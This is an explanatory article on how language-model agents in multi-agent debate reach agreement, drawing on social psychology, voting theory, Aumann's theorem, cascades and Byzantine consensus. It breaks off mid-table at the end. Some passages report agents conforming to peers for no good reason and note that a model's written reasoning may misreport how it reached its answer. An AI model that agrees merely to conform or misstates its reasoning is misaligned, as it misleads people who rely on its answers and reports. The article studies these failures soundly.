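# Agreement among AI agents that reason together in natural language: consensus, persuasion and conformity

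## How do AI agents exchange conclusions in natural language?

In multi-agent debate, several AI agents answer the same question, read one another's written reasoning and revise their answers over one or more rounds. Most or all of them usually reach the same conclusion. Many later studies start from the version in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), which was proposed in the hope that agents would catch one another's mistakes and give more accurate answers. But agreement is hard to interpret when the agents have read each other's reasoning. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a question about evidence, because three agents with the same answer may supply three pieces of evidence or a single decision that two of them copied from the third.

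### What an agent sees and what it returns

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. An agent, here, is a language model run in a loop. It receives and writes messages and has its own context, which is the text the model processes each time it writes. Many agents can also search the web or run code, but they need only text to exchange conclusions.

An agent receives its peers' responses as text added to its context, and has no other view of them. In the experiments of Batra and colleagues, an agent receives the question, its own previous response and the other agents' previous responses in each new round. The agent has no direct way to take into account that one peer has a good record on such questions, or that all the peers are copies of one model, unless someone includes this in the context.

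Each agent returns a passage of reasoning followed by a final answer in a fixed format. For school mathematics, Du and colleagues asked agents to end their response with a single number inside a box. A short program extracts only that number, so two agents count as agreeing when they give the same answer, even if their arguments are incompatible.

### The basic protocol

Each agent first answers the question without seeing any other agent's response (round 0). The agents are often copies of one model, but their answers still differ because a model picks its words partly at random. A program then pastes each agent's response into the other agents' contexts, with an instruction to use these solutions as additional information and give an updated answer. Each agent writes a new response, and the program can repeat the step with the new responses. Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and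 two rounds.

An agent can revise its answer by adopting only part of another agent's solution. In one example, two agents counted the gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly answered 595 and the other answered 225. After reading the first agent's solution, the second adopted the right number of rubies but kept its mistake about the emeralds, and answered 560. It answered 595 only a round later.

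Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, write the protocol down formally and add the usual last step, a majority vote. If $x$ is the question and $R_i^{(t)}$ the set of responses from round $t-1$ that agent $i$ can see, its own included, then the agent's response in round $t$ is

$$y_{i,t} = D(x; R_i^{(t)})$$

where $D$ stands for one round of reading and revising. After $T$ rounds a voting function $V$ takes the most common answer among the $N$ agents:

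$$y_T = V(y_{1,T}, \ldots, y_{N,T})$$

All agents update at the same time, so none of them sees a peer's answer from the current round. When $T = 0$, the formula reduces to a majority vote over first answers, so that vote is the natural baseline for the accuracy of debate.

Here is an invented exchange on the question "Which city was the capital of Brazil in 1955?" The right answer is Rio de Janeiro.

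| Agent | First answer (round 0) | After reading the others (round 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A | The government moved to Brasília in 1960 and sat in Rio before that. Final answer: Rio de Janeiro | My answer stands. Final answer: Rio de Janeiro |
| B | Rio was the most famous Brazilian city of the time, so it must have been the capital. Final answer: Rio de Janeiro | The others' solutions do not change my view. Final answer: Rio de Janeiro |
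| C | The capital of Brazil is Brasília. Final answer: Brasília | After reviewing the other solutions, I agree with them. Final answer: Rio de Janeiro |

A vote gives Rio both before and after the exchange, but the exchange changed agent C's answer and turned a two-to-one majority into unanimity.

Du and colleagues note that the protocol doesn't guarantee convergence, though in practice their agents nearly always settled on one answer, which was not always correct. Agents reached consensus faster when the prompt asked for an update "based off" the other agents' opinions than when it offered those opinions as additional advice. The researchers found the models rather "agreeable" and suspected that training on human instructions and preferences was the reason. Some of the agreement in a debate may therefore come from the prompt and the training rather than the arguments.

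### Who reads whom

Choi and colleagues describe a debate as a graph, with a link between any two agents that see each other's responses. In the basic version, every agent reads every other agent's responses. A group of five therefore processes a total of 20 peer responses per round, which grows roughly with the square of the group's size.

Agents have less to read when each is linked to only a few others. If the same five agents are arranged in a ring and each reads only its two neighbours, the total number of messages read per round falls to 10, but an argument needs two rounds to reach the whole group. This delay may be useful, since errors also spread more slowly.

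In the third option, a central agent collects the other agents' responses and writes the updated response itself in every round. Du and colleagues used a milder form when a larger group's responses became too long to paste into the context. A language model condensed the other agents' responses into one summary, and each agent still revised its own response. In both cases, agents rely on a single text instead of reading their peers' responses directly, so they miss any objection that the text leaves out.

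Agents can also take turns. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) studies committees in which a component called a router determines which member replies to which earlier contribution. The order of speaking then matters too, because later speakers respond to an argument that earlier ones have already shaped.

### Debate for a shared answer and debate before a judge

Researchers use the word "debate" for two different procedures. In the protocol above, the agents write for one another, any of them may change its answer, and together they reach a joint conclusion. In the other kind, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 as a safety technique, the agents argue before a human judge, who decides which of them is right. Qian distinguishes the two by purpose, with the first meant to generate answers and the second meant to help a judge assess answers that the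 judge may be unable to produce or verify alone.

The instructions differ accordingly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) prints the prompt for consultancy, a related set-up with a single adviser. The adviser must defend an assigned statement for three rounds, in at most 100 words each time, with the stated goal of persuading the judge. It cannot concede the point and still follow these instructions, whereas Agent C was free to concede and did. Agents in the shared-answer protocol also persuade one another, but their instructions don't state persuasion as a goal.

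### Why the agents write to each other in ordinary language

Designers have agents exchange conclusions in natural language partly because any language model can take in text from any other. This lets them combine models from different companies without knowing how the models work inside. Du and colleagues stress that their method needs only "black-box access", that is, the ability to send text to a model and get text back. People can also read the messages. An engineer who opens the log of the Brazilian exchange can see that agent A gave a checkable date and agent B gave a poor argument. However, a model's written reasoning may misreport how it reached its answer.

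Exchanging reasoning as text also takes a lot of computation. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a one-round exchange among five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The system used an average of 7,019 tokens (word fragments) per question when agents saw their peers' full reasoning, and 4,522 when they saw only their peers' answers.

Exchanging only answers, or votes, therefore uses the least text. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) gives the model only a list of people and the option each of them favours. The receiver can see how many others hold a view but has no reasoning to check, so the good and bad arguments in the Brazilian case would look identical.

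An agent could also give a confidence score with its answer, for example from 0 to 100. This would help if answers with higher scores were more likely to be correct. But Du and colleagues found that when copies of the same model gave conflicting answers to a question, each reported high confidence when asked, so a receiving agent could not have used the scores to choose between the answers.

A more radical alternative is for models to exchange hidden states, the long lists of numbers they compute while processing text, instead of words. Batra and colleagues mention several such designs from 2025 and 2026. Hidden states may carry more information than a sentence, but the designer needs access to the inside of the models, and people can't read the logged messages because they contain only numbers.

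### What happened to agent C?

Consensus is the state in which all agents, or a required share of them, state the same conclusion. The three agents reached it in round 1. Consensus is judged by the agents' extracted answers, and friendly language is a poor substitute for them. When Qian varied the tone of the instructions given to committees discussing political and social questions, tone changed how much agreement members reported far more than it changed their answers. Under friendly instructions, 70.7 to 96.3 per cent of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker, depending on the committee, compared with 9.5 to 19.3 per cent under hostile instructions. Yet in more than 90 per cent of comparisons, the members' last chosen option was the same as their first.

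Agent C's change from Brasília to Rio is a correction, because it replaces a wrong answer with the right one. If A and B had both written Brasília, and C had switched from Rio to Brasília, the change would have been a corruption. An observer needs to know only the right answer to tell the two apart, so the labels give no information about why the agent changed its answer.

Persuasion and conformity differ in what causes an agent to change its answer. Persuasion is a change caused by the content or manner of a message, whether or not the message supports the conclusion. A's remark about 1960 was a good reason and B's remark about fame was not, since fame does not make a city a capital, but agent C was persuaded if either one changed its answer. Conformity is a change of stated answer caused by the fact that others hold that answer, whatever their reasons. Perhaps C would have switched to any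 city that both its peers named.

The visible record is consistent with each of these explanations, because C would write "I agree with them" in every case. It is also consistent with C changing its answer on a second try without seeing the other agents' answers. Hao and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, on which their five agents had disagreed, and asked each agent again without showing it any peer's answer. The answer changed in 37 per cent of cases. This figure is specific to the model and the prompt, but it is large enough that a count of changed answers is, on its own, weak evidence of influence.

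Their design suggests that one could test agent C by running the second round three times from the same starting point: once with no peers, once with the peers' bare answers, and once with their full reasoning. If C keeps Brasília in the first run but changes its answer in the second, it didn't need the peers' reasons to change. If it changes only in the third, the text of the messages made the difference. The first outcome wouldn't prove that C simply gave in to its peers, because their two answers can be useful information.

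### Asch's lines and the two kinds of influence

Psychologists found this ambiguity in people long before language models existed. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, reported experiments in which seven to nine college students said aloud which of three lines matched a standard line in length. All but one worked for the experimenter and gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. The 123 students who were in the minority went along with the wrong answer in 36.8 per cent of their judgments on those trials, whereas people who do the task alone err less than 1 per cent of the time.

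The error rate rose from 3.6 per cent with one opponent to 13.6 per cent with two and 31.8 per cent with three, but further opponents added little. With one partner who answered truthfully, the rate fell to about a quarter of its level under a unanimous majority.

The rate has replicated fairly well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern and found 33 per cent errors, or 25 per cent when they paid for correct answers. But popular accounts leave out most of Asch's data. *Manufacturing Pessimism* points out that roughly 68 per cent of the critical answers were independent, and about a quarter of his subjects never yielded.

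Those who did yield gave different reasons in interviews after the experiment. Some students had concluded that they were wrong and the group was right. Others said they went along so as not to spoil the experimenter's results. The answer sheets don't distinguish between these reasons, which helps explain why Asch (1952) regarded the interviews as an indispensable source of evidence.

Deutsch and Gerard named the two motives in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, published in the same year as Asch's article. Informational influence leads a person to accept what others say "as evidence about reality". Normative influence leads a person to meet the expectations of others. They illustrate the difference with a measuring instrument. Someone who learns that a reliable device has measured the lines differently may well change their mind because of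 the evidence, without any social pressure.

Deutsch and Gerard varied the setting to separate the two kinds of influence. Students who answered face to face made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the majority. Those who answered by pressing buttons behind partitions still made 5.92, which Deutsch and Gerard took as a sign of informational influence, though some students had not understood that their answers were anonymous. When another set of students, also behind partitions, were told that the groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets, the average rose to 12.47. Nearly half of these students mentioned feeling an obligation to the group.

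Both influences count as conformity in the sense defined above, because in both an agent is swayed by the others' answers rather than their reasons. Agent C would be sensible to treat the others' answers as evidence, provided they were reached independently. But if it switched because the prompt presents dissent as awkward, it would add nothing to the group's knowledge.

Bito and colleagues applied the distinction between normative and informational influence to language models, using a question with no right answer, whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. They gave each model a private preference and a list of peers who favoured the other fruit. They tested normative influence by announcing either a named or an anonymous ballot, and informational influence by mentioning that the peers had seen the room. Four of six models moved towards the peers more often when the ballot was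 named, and five of six did so when the prompt said the peers had seen the room. Since a model faces no social consequences after the vote, "normative" here describes which sentence in the prompt shifted the vote. The votes can't show whether anything like a motive lies behind the shift.

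## When is agreement between reasoners evidence that they are right?

Two people who give the same answer provide more evidence for it than one person does, provided that each would have given it without the other. How much more depends on how they came to agree. Most of the theory is older than language models and assumes only that the reasoners have some evidence and form opinions based on it.

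### Voters who decide alone

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the first result of this sort in 1785. In his jury theorem, a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Each voter is right with the same probability $p$, and the votes are independent, which means that one voter's mistake does not change the chance that another voter is mistaken. Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right if $p$ is above one half, with a probability that approaches 1, and more likely to be wrong if $p$ is below one half.

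Take three independent voters who are each right 70 per cent of the time. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

If two more voters join a single voter, and each of the three is independently right 70 per cent of the time, the new voters change the result only when they both vote against the first. They correct a wrong vote with probability $0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.147$ and overturn a right one with probability $0.7 \times 0.3^2 = 0.063$. The difference, 0.084, raises the group's accuracy from 70 to 78.4 per cent. In a larger group, two more voters can change the result only when the sides differ by one vote, and then the same comparison applies. A majority of 11 such voters is right 92.2 per cent of the time, and a majority of 25 about 98.3 per cent. If each of three voters is right only 40 per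 cent of the time, their majority is right 35.2 per cent of the time.

These percentages describe a vote before anyone has counted it. Once the count is in, a unanimous vote is much better evidence than a split one. Bayes's rule gives the size of the difference: start with the odds before hearing any votes, and for each vote multiply by the chance of hearing it if the answer is right, divided by the chance of hearing it if the answer is wrong. For a voter who is right 70 per cent of the time this ratio is 0.7/0.3, or 7 to 3. With even odds at the start, three independent voters who agree give

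$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^3 = \frac{343}{27} \approx 12.7$$

to 1, which is a probability of 92.7 per cent. A two-to-one split gives only 7 to 3, because the opposing votes cancel and leave the evidence of a single voter.

Agreement can be even stronger evidence when a question has more than two possible answers. Suppose there are four equally likely options, and a voter who errs picks one of the three wrong ones at random. Three independent voters will all pick a given wrong option only once in a thousand times, and the odds that a unanimous answer is right rise to about 114 to 1. But this only works if mistakes are spread across the wrong options, and they won't be when one wrong answer is especially tempting, such as Brasília in the exchange about Brazil's former capital.

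### Copies and shared sources

Now suppose that two of the three voters repeated what the third said. They would have agreed with her whether she was right or wrong, so their votes multiply the odds by 1, leaving them at 7 to 3. A listener who treated the three votes as independent would be 92.7 per cent confident when the evidence supports 70 per cent.

Partial copying falls between full copying and independent judgment. If each of the other two reasoners has an even chance of copying the first and otherwise judges alone, each agrees with the first 85 per cent of the time when the first is right and 65 per cent of the time when it is wrong. Three agreeing votes then give odds of about 4 to 1 that the answer is right.

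Voters can lose their independence without communicating. Condorcet's theorem requires votes to be independent given the right answer. This means that if someone who already knows the right answer learns that one voter missed it, that must not make it more likely that another did. Three students who learned from the same faulty textbook violate this condition, because they will make the same mistake even in separate rooms.

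The correlation $\rho$ between two voters' correctness measures the loss. It is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. To turn it into a number of voters, score each voter 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each score has variance $p(1-p)$, and if every pair of voters has the same correlation, the share of right votes in a group of $N$ has variance

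$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\bigl[1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr]$$

For $n$ independent voters the variance is $p(1-p)/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number of independent voters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation $\rho$ | 3 voters | 10 voters | 100 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

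As $N$ grows, the effective number of voters approaches $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.5, even a million voters would carry no more weight than two independent ones. Batra and colleagues apply the formula to debating language models and find that after twelve rounds, their three agents carried little more weight than one voter.

The formula doesn't include $p$, so three independent voters who are usually wrong still count as three. It also matches only the spread of the votes, and groups with the same spread can have majorities that differ in accuracy. Three voters who are each right 70 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, can produce a majority that is right anywhere from 59.5 to 80.5 per cent of the time. The majority is right 80.5 per cent of the time if the voters err either one at a time, so that the other two outvote the mistake, or all at once. It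 is right 59.5 per cent of the time if no voter ever errs alone.

### Reasoners who hear each other's opinions

Condorcet's voters never speak to one another. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, asked what happens when two people know each other's opinions. Call them Alice and Bob. His theorem has three premises:

- Alice and Bob start from the same prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information.
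- Both update by Bayes's rule on what they privately observe. The result is their posterior.
- Their posteriors for some event are common knowledge. Both know them, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

Under these premises the two posteriors must be equal, even if Alice and Bob have seen quite different things.

To prove this, let $E$ be everything that is common knowledge between them. This includes Alice's posterior $q_A$, so every observation she could have made that is compatible with $E$ must lead her to $q_A$. The probability of the event given $E$ is an average of its probabilities given each of these observations, so it is also $q_A$. The same argument for Bob shows that this probability is $q_B$, so $q_A = q_B$.

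Alice and Bob can know each other's opinions and still disagree. Aumann's example has four equally likely states, represented here by cards. Someone draws a card numbered 1 to 4. Alice learns whether it is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), while Bob learns only whether it is the 4. Each then gives the probability that the card is the 1 or the 4. Suppose it is the 1. Alice says one half. Bob has ruled out only the 4, so he says one third. Each could have worked out the other's opinion in advance, yet they differ. Their opinions aren't common knowledge, because Bob thinks the card may be the 3, and in that case Alice could not have known what he would say.

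If they keep announcing their opinions, the difference disappears:

1. Alice says one half. She would say so with a low card or a high one, so Bob learns nothing.
2. Bob says one third. With the 4 he would have been certain, so both now know that it isn't the 4.
3. Alice says one half again. With a high card she would now know that it was the 3, and would have said zero. Bob can therefore rule out the 3.
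4. Bob is left with the 1 and the 2, and says one half.

Alice said the same thing twice, but Bob learned something only the second time. He was working out what she must have seen to say it, rather than compromising with her.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such an exchange always ends in agreement if each person could have made only a finite number of different observations. Agreement may take a long time, since for any number $n$ there is a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting opinions for $n-1$ steps and agree at the next one. Approximate agreement takes less communication. Scott Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two such reasoners can bring their opinions within $\varepsilon$ of each other, with high probability, by exchanging on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ bits, however much each knows.

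Aumann acknowledged that real people fall short of the premises. He observed that people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily" about probabilities. He thought this was inconclusive evidence against common priors, since people may also suspect each other of systematic bias. An opinion on its own can also hide how much evidence supports it. In another of his examples, two people toss a coin whose bias they don't know. Someone who sees three heads in four tosses puts the probability of heads on the next toss at two thirds, but so does someone who sees a single toss land heads, so a listener who hears only the probability can't tell which evidence the speaker has.

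### Agreement that leaves the evidence unshared

Aumann's theorem guarantees that Alice and Bob will agree, but the opinion they agree on may not reflect most of what they know. Suppose each flips a fair coin, sees only that coin, and must say how likely it is that the two coins match. Alice says one half whether she saw heads or tails, and so does Bob. They agree at once, and exchanging opinions again gives them no new information. Yet together they know the answer, and either could have let the other work it out by saying how their own coin landed.

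*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) uses a version of this example to define false consensus and identifies a condition that rules it out. If the private observations are independent given the answer, reasoners who share a prior and approximately agree have also approximately pooled their information. Condorcet's theorem requires the same independence. The two coins don't satisfy it because, although they are independent of each other at first, anyone who knows that they match can infer one from the other.

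*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) reaches a similar result using the idea of substitutes. Two pieces of information are substitutes if knowing one makes the other less valuable, as with readings from two thermometers in the same room. The two coins are complements, because one alone is useless but both together settle the question. If the observations are substitutes, and remain so however the conversation narrows down the possibilities, agreement implies accuracy. Accuracy here means being close to what Alice and Bob would believe if they pooled everything they had seen. If both thermometers are faulty, Alice and Bob can be accurate in this sense and still be wrong about the temperature.

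Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis regarded failures like the coin example as rare. In their model, if the probabilities are not specially chosen, Alice and Bob will with probability 1 reach the same opinion as if they had shared their observations directly. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* uses slightly loaded dice to explain why, and the same reasoning applies to coins. If both coins land heads 51 per cent of the time, Alice says 0.51 after heads and 0.49 after tails, so Bob can infer how her coin landed. This works only if she states the exact figure and he works out what it implies. He learns nothing if she says "about half". The reviewer concluded that people who try to imitate the procedure are likely to get stuck, and that the key to agreement is telling each other what they observed.

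Another example in the review combines discussion with the problem of shared sources. A coin is equally likely to be biased 90 per cent towards heads or 90 per cent towards tails. Someone flips it twice, and Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the flips, chosen at random, so they may see the same one. Both see heads, and both are 90 per cent confident that the coin favours heads. When they exchange these opinions, they settle on about 94 per cent, because they don't know whether they saw the same flip. The right figure is 90 per cent if they did and nearly 99 per cent if they didn't. They could find out by saying which flip they saw, but not by repeating how confident they are.

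An outsider also cannot judge such an exchange from the opinions alone. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved that any finite sequence of stated probabilities could be the start of a conversation between two perfectly rational people, except that when one expresses complete certainty, the other must agree immediately. They construct a case in which both people say one quarter twice and then both jump to three quarters. Several rounds of stable agreement therefore do not prove that the people have shared their evidence.

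### Cascades

The next difficulty arises when people act in turn and see only what earlier people chose. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, illustrates it with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred people know that A has a 51 per cent chance of being the better one. Each has also received a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine favour B, but the person with the tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers that the first had a tip for A, which cancels her own tip for B, so she goes by the 51 per cent and chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her tip had been, so her choice gives the third person no information. He is therefore in the same position as she was, as is everyone after him. All hundred choose A, though their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better.

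*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) analyses the same pattern. An informational cascade begins when a person does best to follow earlier choices regardless of her own information. People in a cascade reason correctly, and they follow others only because of what Deutsch and Gerard call informational influence, not because they feel pressure to fit in.

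How often a cascade is wrong is easy to calculate when both options are equally likely to be right at the start and each private signal is right 70 per cent of the time. Assume, as Banerjee does, that people whose evidence is evenly balanced follow their own signal. The first two people then always reveal their signals. If they agree, the third has two signals against at most one and follows them, and so does everyone after. If they disagree, their choices cancel and the process starts afresh with the next pair. A pair is right with probability 0.49, wrong with probability 0.09 and split otherwise, so the share of sequences that lock onto the wrong answer is

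$$\frac{0.09}{0.49 + 0.09} \approx 0.155$$

A cascade is wrong 15.5 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a person deciding alone. Its error rate stays the same however many people follow, whereas a majority vote among people who decide separately is wrong 12.6 per cent of the time with seven voters and less than 2 per cent with 25. An observer who sees a thousand identical choices in a cascade has only the evidence of the two signals that started it, which give odds of 49 to 9 that the choice is right.

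The result depends on the rule for ties. Bikhchandani and colleagues let an undecided person choose at random, which makes the second person's choice a less reliable guide to her signal. By their formula, the share of wrong cascades is then 24.7 per cent.

A cascade is also fragile, because it rests on little evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a small amount of new public information can reverse the behaviour of the whole crowd. They also compare their model with one in which people see their predecessors' signals as well as their choices. In that model, each person's signal adds to the shared evidence even when that person follows the crowd, and a long enough run of contrary signals eventually reverses the crowd's choice. A wrong cascade can therefore last only while people pass on their conclusions without the evidence for them.

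Banerjee's remedy is instead to stop the first few people in the queue from seeing anyone else's choice. Those few can't learn from others, but everyone after them gains several independent opinions. In his model, people may all agree to this rule if they don't yet know their place in the queue.

### Old information counted as new

People in a cascade reason correctly from what they can see. A less careful reasoner may forget that a message can repeat what she has already heard. Economists Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel called this persuasion bias in 2003. If she hears the same 70 per cent reliable report three times and treats each hearing as new evidence, her confidence rises from 70 to 92.7 per cent, even though all three hearings come from a single observation.

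The mistake is harder to notice when the information returns in someone else's words. Kong and Schoenebeck point to it in the DeGroot model, a popular account of how opinions spread in networks, where people repeatedly replace their estimate with an average of their own and their neighbours' estimates without considering how the neighbours' information is linked.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol estimate the attendance at a concert. Their first estimates are independent and equally reliable, so the best combined estimate is the plain average, 50. Alice talks to Bob and Carol, who don't talk to each other. Everyone gives equal weight to each estimate they have, including their own.

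| Round | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 56.7 | 55 | 55 |
| 3 | 55.6 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

Alice reaches the best estimate in round 1 and then abandons it. She treats the 60s from Bob and Carol as new evidence for a larger crowd, although her own first guess of 90 makes up half the weight in each. The group settles on about 55.7, which gives Alice's first guess a weight of three sevenths and each of the others two sevenths. She has more influence only because she talks to more people. DeMarzo and colleagues concluded more generally that, under persuasion bias, people's influence on the consensus depends on their position in the network as well as on the quality of their information.

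Alice could avoid the error because she knows that Bob averaged his own estimate with her 90. She can work out that his estimate was 30 and stay at 50. To do the same in a larger network, she would need to know who had heard what from whom, and in which round.

### Agreement on the answer without agreement on the reasons

A group can also agree on a conclusion while its members disagree about why it holds. Legal scholars noticed the problem in courts with several judges, and the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit generalised it in 2002 as the discursive dilemma. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. The law requires damages if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

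| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break its terms? | Does the defendant owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. Two of the three judges accept each premise, and the premises together require damages, yet two of the three vote against damages. Judges 2 and 3 agree on the verdict while each rejects the other's reason for it. Adding premises widens the gap between support for each premise and support for all of them. With three premises, 80 per cent of a group can accept each one while only 40 per cent accept all three.

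List and Pettit proved that no procedure gives a consistent set of group judgments in every case if it combines the judges' views one proposition at a time and treats all judges and all propositions alike. So the court has to either vote on the premises and deduce the verdict, or vote on the verdict directly.

Neither voting on the premises nor voting on the verdict is always more accurate. Suppose each judge is right about each premise 70 per cent of the time, independently, and draws the correct conclusion from those judgements. If both premises are true, a vote on the premises gives the right verdict 61.5 per cent of the time, and a vote on the verdict only 48.5 per cent. If just one premise is true, a vote on the verdict is right more often, 88.6 per cent of the time compared with 83.1 per cent for a vote on the premises. But some of the judges' correct votes are then lucky, because a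 judge who rejects the true premise and accepts the false one still votes, correctly, against damages.

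## Can groups of language-model agents reach agreement reliably?

A program that runs a debate among agents needs rules for which answers count as the same and when to stop. Both rules affect how often the agents seem to agree.

### How a system decides that its agents agree

The simplest rule for detecting agreement is to compare the extracted answers character by character. This works for boxed numbers and multiple-choice letters but is unreliable for free text. If one agent writes "Rio" and another "Rio de Janeiro", the program wrongly records a disagreement. Two agents that both write "Georgia" match even if one means the country and the other the American state. A language model can compare the meanings instead, but its mistakes then affect the count.

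The system must also set what share of the group has to agree. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven decision rules in groups of three agents built on Meta's Llama 3 models, keeping everything else the same. Under three of the rules, each agent stated whether it agreed with the previous message, and the discussion ended when more than 50 per cent, more than 66 per cent or all of the agents agreed, depending on the rule. Reaching agreement took 1.42 rounds on average. A low threshold can end the discussion before a dissenting agent with the right answer has persuaded anyone, while a unanimity rule lets any single agent block a decision.

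Under the other four rules, the agents discussed the question for three rounds, voted on the proposed answers, and went back to discussion after a tie. One of these rules, approval voting, lets an agent vote for as many answers as it likes. It left 59 per cent of discussions undecided because agents often voted for every answer.

No rule was best for every kind of question. On murder mysteries, groups of the smaller Llama model scored 54.8 per cent with voting (excluding approval voting) and 28.4 per cent with the agreement thresholds. On MMLU-Pro, the thresholds did better, scoring 36.0 per cent compared with 31.1 for voting. On StrategyQA, a test of multi-step reasoning, the two differed by 0.2 points. Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, also tried a judge, a designated agent that picks the final answer, which suited logic tasks better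 than the thresholds did. A judge avoids ties, but the result depends on one agent's reading of the arguments.

Many systems stop after a fixed number of rounds; Du and colleagues mostly used two. This makes the amount of computation predictable, but some groups stop while their answers are still changing and others continue with nothing left to discuss. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) replaces the fixed number with a statistical test of the kind researchers use to monitor clinical trials. A language model scores how far the agents agree, and the test uses the scores to determine when to end the debate. The test assumes that the model scores agreement correctly.

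One model can also both decide when to stop the debate and choose the answer, as in *Meta-Moderator* (2026). With small Llama models as debaters, this moderator scored 72.0 per cent on StrategyQA. The score fell to 66.2 per cent when the moderator only decided when to stop and a majority vote chose the answer, and to 62.0 per cent when the moderator only chose the answer after three rounds.

Another option is to stop when the discussion no longer makes progress. *HCP-MAD* (2026), a system in which two different agents debate, checks for deadlocks, in which each agent keeps its own answer round after round, and exchanges, in which the agents swap answers and then swap them back. A test that only checked whether answers changed would count an exchange as progress.

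Agents may settle on an answer, even unanimously, and still be wrong. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined stopping a debate as soon as all agents agree, using three models from different companies. Debates that ended in agreement usually did so in the first or second round. Among those that ended before the last round, the agreed answer was right 94.9 per cent of the time in mathematics but only 67.9 per cent in law. Quick agreement isn't a good sign in itself, since Du and colleagues found that prompting agents to be more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

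Wang and colleagues propose a rule that sometimes leaves the decision to a person even when the agents agree unanimously. Each agent gives a probability for every option, and the system shortlists the options whose average probability clears a cut-off. The designers choose the cut-off using questions with known answers, so that the shortlist includes the right answer about 95 per cent of the time. If the shortlist has more than one option, a person decides. Applied after the last round, the rule flagged 81.9 per cent of the unanimous wrong answers, but also 31.9 per cent of the unanimous right ones. A simpler rule that required an average probability of 95 per cent did nearly as well, flagging 79.4 per cent of the unanimous wrong answers and 26.8 per cent of the unanimous right ones.

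### Consensus among computers that may lie

Engineers met a related problem long before language models, in systems of computers that must settle on one value although some of them are faulty. In distributed computing, a consensus protocol has to meet three conditions:

- Agreement: all honest participants decide on the same value.
- Validity: the value is a legitimate one. In one common version, an honest participant must have proposed it.
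- Termination: every honest participant eventually decides.

Each condition rules out a trivial way to satisfy the others. Computers that always answer zero agree and finish at once but ignore their inputs, while computers that never decide avoid disagreement but never finish. "Honest" here means only that a participant follows the protocol, so an honest participant can be mistaken. A Byzantine participant may send anything, including different messages to different recipients.

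In 1980, Pease, Shostak and Lamport, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, proved that $N$ participants can tolerate $B$ Byzantine ones only if

$$N \geq 3B + 1$$

Two years later, *The Byzantine Generals Problem* by Lamport, Shostak and Pease retold the problem as a story about generals, some of them traitors, who must agree by messenger on whether to attack a city.

Three agents can't guarantee agreement if one of them may lie. Suppose one agent, the lead, has to give a number to agents 1 and 2. Agent 1 receives 20 from the lead, but agent 2 reports that the lead sent it 30. Either agent 2 is lying or the lead sent two different numbers, and agent 1 can't tell which. Agent 1 must adopt 20 if the lead is honest, and because it can't tell the two cases apart, it must also adopt 20 if the lead is lying. For the same reason, agent 2 must adopt whatever the lead sends it. A lying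 lead can therefore leave the two honest agents with different numbers, 20 and 30.

A fourth agent, the lead, solves the problem and sends its number to agents 1, 2 and 3. Each of these three tells the other two what it received, then adopts the number it has heard most often.

| | Agent 3 lies | The lead lies |
|---|---|---|
| The lead sends to agents 1, 2 and 3 | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 30 |
| Agent 1 hears from the lead, agent 2 and agent 3 | 20, 20, 30 | 20, 20, 30 |
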